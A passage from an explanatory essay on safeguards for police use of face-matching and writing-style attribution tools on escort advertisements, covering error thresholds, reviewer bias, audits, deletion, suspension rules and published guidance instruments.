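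### A threshold tied to an error rate

To set a threshold, or cut-off score, the force finds the score that only, say, 0.1% of its non-matching pairs exceed. It then checks that threshold on a fresh set of pairs, because a threshold nearly always looks better on the data used to choose it. The written policy should state the error rate as well as the score, since the same score can correspond to a different error rate after a software update.

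This control prevents officers from lowering the threshold whenever they want more leads. British police have already faced pressure to do so with facial recognition. In tests published in December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory found that, at one setting, the search software for the Police National Database produced false positives for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained about losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

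The forces' complaint had some basis, because some of the lost matches were presumably correct. But the number of leads cannot show whether the threshold should be lowered, because false matches also count as leads. Anyone who proposes a lower threshold should have to state how many more false matches it will produce and whom they will affect.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Experiments on face matching give reason to doubt how much it helps to have a human check every result, a safeguard that suppliers and police often cite in response to worries about errors. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people were more accurate when they saw the decisions of a simulated automated facial recognition system, but still did worse than the system alone. When the system made mistakes only on pairs that people normally find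 easy, participants often failed to correct them. They also overruled many of its correct decisions.

A system's score can affect how people see the evidence. In an experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, 149 participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates that facial recognition had supposedly returned, none of whom was the right person. The researchers randomly gave the candidates either confidence scores or biographical details, such as a criminal record. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score or the incriminating background looked most like the perpetrator.

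Hiding the score and showing only "match" or "no match" may not help. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) tested people on pairs of faces, only 10% of which were mismatches. People who saw only the system's decision were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system in that experiment was always right, so participants would have done best to always agree with it. Advertisement software may be wrong most of the time, in which case deferring to it would do far more harm.

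Experience does not always make people better at checking face-search results. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students at checking its lists of possible matches, although specialist examiners scored 20 percentage points higher than both groups. People were wrong more than 60% of the time with images of children, which is worrying when the software is used to search for missing children.

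These experiments used faces, and nobody appears to have published a similar one on police officers checking matches of writing style. Officers would probably find style harder to judge than faces, because most people have little practice at it and cannot know how common a phrase is across thousands of advertisements.

A reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the score, and should not be the detective who already suspects the man. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) notes that people prefer information that fits what they already believe, and that researchers have studied this less in people working with machines. The reviewer also needs enough time, and rejecting a match should take no more paperwork than accepting it. An instruction to "use your judgement" is not enough for officers who feel obliged to act on a score, as some did in the Traffic Jam trial.

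*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes adding a "reflection machine", which prompts users to reconsider their decision, and a "defeater", which gives them a reason to doubt the software's recommendation. For Mia's sixth advertisement, a useful defeater would be a note that 300 other advertisers use the same sentence. The proposal rests on a philosophical argument about judgement and responsibility, so a force that adopts it should test whether reviewers make fewer mistakes.

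The most direct way to check reviewers is to mix known false matches and known true ones into their normal work. If they accept half of the false matches, the review is weak, and if they also reject half of the true ones, they are guessing. Weak review can affect many people. In the earlier example of nationwide scanning, analysts dismissed 80% of the false flags, and 495 people received an unnecessary visit. If analysts had dismissed only 40%, 1,485 people would have received one.

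### Explanations that change with the tool

Some programs highlight the words that contributed most to a match, to help reviewers judge it. Saxena tried this on the hidden-market model and got inconsistent results. Two tools, Captum and Transformers Interpret, highlighted different words in the same advertisement, although the second is built on the first. For another seller, one tool gave different explanations for very similar advertisements.

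Saxena suggests that the cause may be that the calculation used a single summary position inside the model instead of the whole advertisement. Saxena also acknowledges that such tools do not fully capture how features work together, and that matches relying on both text and photographs are hard to explain with current methods.

Even a consistent explanation would show only which words raised the score, not whether the words are rare, whether someone copied them, or whether the match is right. A force can test the highlighting by removing the highlighted words and comparing the fall in the score with the fall after removing the same number of other words. If the two falls are similar, reviewers should not see the highlighting, because it makes a match look better supported than it is.

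### Logs, deletion and contact with victims

Access logs, which data protection law requires in Europe, are meant to stop officers from looking up former partners, neighbours or sex workers they have met. They work only if somebody reads them. Warning signs include repeated searches for one person with no case number, and hundreds of searches with the same one-word reason. A supervisor can test whether the logs are being checked by arranging an improper search and seeing whether anyone asks about it. The College of Policing's *Code of Practice on police information and records management* (2023) requires British forces to record enough information about their records to control them and decide who has access. That would be difficult if the police could not export a supplier's logs.

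Deletion dates prevent a temporary collection from becoming a permanent one. Deletion has to cover more than the web page, because copies may remain in backups, exported case files and the supplier's archive. The embedding may remain too, and software can still use it to match the advertisement after the text has gone. To test deletion, the force can create a dummy advertisement, let its deletion date pass and then search for it by phone number, text and image. If the search finds it, the system may also be holding data about thousands of real people past the deletion date. A model trained on an advertisement is still influenced by it after the advertisement is deleted, so the force needs to decide when the supplier must retrain the model.

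Before officers approach a possible victim, the force needs rules on who makes contact, how, and what to do if somebody else answers. The caller should never mention the advertisement to a third party, who may be the trafficker, a landlord or a relative who knows nothing about the work. The force can also use the outcome records it needs for judging proportionality to check whether these rules work. If the records show arrests, evictions and deportations but few people accepting help, the rules are failing even if every officer followed them.

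### Outside audits and a route to correction

An outside auditor can examine the controls without having to defend the decision to buy the software. Nobody appears to have published an audit of an escort-advertisement tool in police use, but a useful comparison is the Chicago police department's model for scoring people's risk of being involved in a shooting. In January 2020 the city's Inspector General reported unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and inadequate controls on access. The scoring had also counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

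The police had already retired the model in November 2019. In 2016, the research organisation RAND had found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to become victims of shootings than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police then changed the model, so the evaluation did not show whether later versions worked. Still, the department kept scoring people for three more years without showing that the scoring protected them.

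An audit is failing if the supplier chooses the test data, the auditor cannot see rejected matches, or the same recommendations appear every year. The auditor should publish the error rates and the number of people contacted, leaving out details that would identify victims or help traffickers avoid detection.

A correction procedure stops a known mistake from spreading. Suppose Mia shows that the sixth advertisement is not hers. An analyst must break the link, tell everyone who received it and make sure that the next update does not restore it. If the pair was in the training data, the supplier must also correct the label. The force can test the procedure by entering a known error and checking it again after the next update. If a system produces thousands of false flags but has recorded no corrections in a year, it almost certainly has no working correction procedure.

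Few people will ask for a record to be removed if they do not know it exists. Saxena invites hidden-market sellers to request the removal of their information, but nobody notified the people in the escort datasets, because their contact details were old and notifying them was impractical. Police who cannot notify individuals could at least publish the names of the tools they use.

### When to switch it off

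A force should decide in advance what would make it stop using the system, because officers may rely on it and the contract may have years left by the time a problem appears. The conditions could include an error rate above the stated limit, an untested update, a failed deletion test, or a year without evidence that the system helped anyone. Someone outside the unit that uses the system should have the power to suspend its use.

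Any rule for suspending the software after errors has to allow for chance. Suppose the permitted false match rate is 0.1% and the force tests 300 new independent pairs every quarter. Even if the software is exactly at the limit, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error, so stopping at the first error would often suspend software that is within the limit. The chance of three or more errors is only about 0.4%, but it would be about 58% if the true rate had risen to 1%. A sensible rule would therefore be to run a larger test after one error and suspend the software after three.

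After suspending the system, police need to recheck the leads from the affected period and tell prosecutors which cases relied on them. They also need another way to search for missing children, or that search will become a reason never to suspend the system. If one of the force's own conditions for suspension is met and it keeps granting exceptions, the suspension rule has failed.

### The Maastricht questionnaire and its authors' own study

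Much of the published advice on controlling these systems consists of questions for the people who build and run them. *Responsible Guidelines for Authorship Attribution Tasks in NLP* turns four principles into 31 questions: eight on privacy and data protection, nine on fairness and non-discrimination, six on transparency and explainability, and eight on societal impact.

The Maastricht guidelines divide a project into three phases and assign each to particular roles. System designers and project managers handle design and planning, developers and quality assurance testers handle development and validation, and end-users take part in deployment and feedback. This is meant to make somebody responsible for every question. A designer, for example, has to explain where the labels came from, and a developer has to explain how users can correct a wrong attribution.

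The group then applied the questions to its own IDTraffickers study and, to its credit, published unflattering answers. The study did not state whether anyone had carried out a data protection impact assessment. It contained no analysis of authors' demographic characteristics, no way for users to correct wrong attributions and no description of human oversight. It mentioned no independent blind assessment or periodic review. In 12 of the 31 answers, the group found that the study had not addressed the matter at all.

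The questionnaire revealed gaps that anyone turning the doctoral research into a police tool would have to fill, although the university's ethics committee had approved the research without objection. A university dataset does not need every safeguard that a police system needs, and some safeguards may have existed without being mentioned in a paper.

Some of the answers are too generous, a normal risk in self-assessment. One describes the word-highlighting methods as a way to simplify the model's logic without losing accuracy, although the thesis reports that such explanations were inconsistent. Another states that the group used the data for their original purpose, because it had compiled the dataset to identify trafficking, but the advertisers' original purpose was to find clients.

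The guidelines describe the questionnaire as an awareness tool, not a checklist. It has no pass mark, and no answer requires anyone to stop the system. Only two of the 31 questions are for end-users, the role that police would usually have. The five roles do not include outside auditors, defence lawyers or the people being advertised.

A questionnaire can help a team notice a missing safeguard while it is still easy to add, and it gives an auditor written answers to check, but it cannot ensure that those answers are true. Any force that employs an analyst can answer yes to "Is there human oversight?" It is more useful to ask for a number that somebody else can verify, such as how many of last quarter's 40 planted false matches reviewers rejected.

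### Two instruments written for police

The *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), by INTERPOL and the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, comes closer to a rule for stopping a system. It has 24 pairs of questions. For each risk, such as inaccurate results or users' inability to challenge them, a police team scores the likelihood and the impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Scores from 15 to 25 are "extreme" and call for urgent action, which can include redesigning or discontinuing the system.

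Multiplication makes the result look more exact than it is. "Very unlikely" has no fixed meaning in the questionnaire, so a team could apply it to one comparison, to a search of 50,000 advertisers or to a whole year of searches.

Under this scoring, agencies may accept only low risks, meaning scores of 1 to 3. If a team rates the impact of a wrongful arrest as "severe", or 4, the risk scores at least 4 even at the lowest likelihood, so the agency cannot accept it. Read strictly, the rule would require the force to make the consequences less serious or give up the system. It would be easier for a team that wants to keep its software to rate the impact as "moderate" instead.

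The same team that runs the project normally fills in the questionnaire. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend outside checks, including regular independent audits, a public register of AI systems and a complaints procedure for people affected by them. But no agency has to adopt these checks, because national authorities "retain full autonomy", according to UNICRI.

The College of Policing (2025), the professional body for police in England and Wales, first published national guidance on data-driven technologies in June 2025. Officers who are unsure what threshold to apply to their work can ask the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's office, the College's productivity team or a national AI board, so a small force can get expertise it probably lacks. The College's companion guidance, *Data ethics*, tells officers to make sure that a data protection impact assessment is completed "where necessary".

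Privacy International, a campaign group, told the consultation on the guidance that existing law already requires police to assess these technologies, but that they do not appear to be doing so. It also doubted that the guidance would reliably lead officers to lawful decisions. The criticism applies to all three instruments, because a force that ignores a legal duty can also ignore advice about it.

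Britain is setting up a national police AI centre within the College of Policing. According to the College's *Police AI Candidate Pack* (2026), the centre will help forces adopt AI "at scale" and shape how they govern and check it. The centre could run the large tests that single forces cannot afford, and share the results. But its success may depend on how many forces adopt the tools, so someone outside the centre should decide whether a tool has failed.
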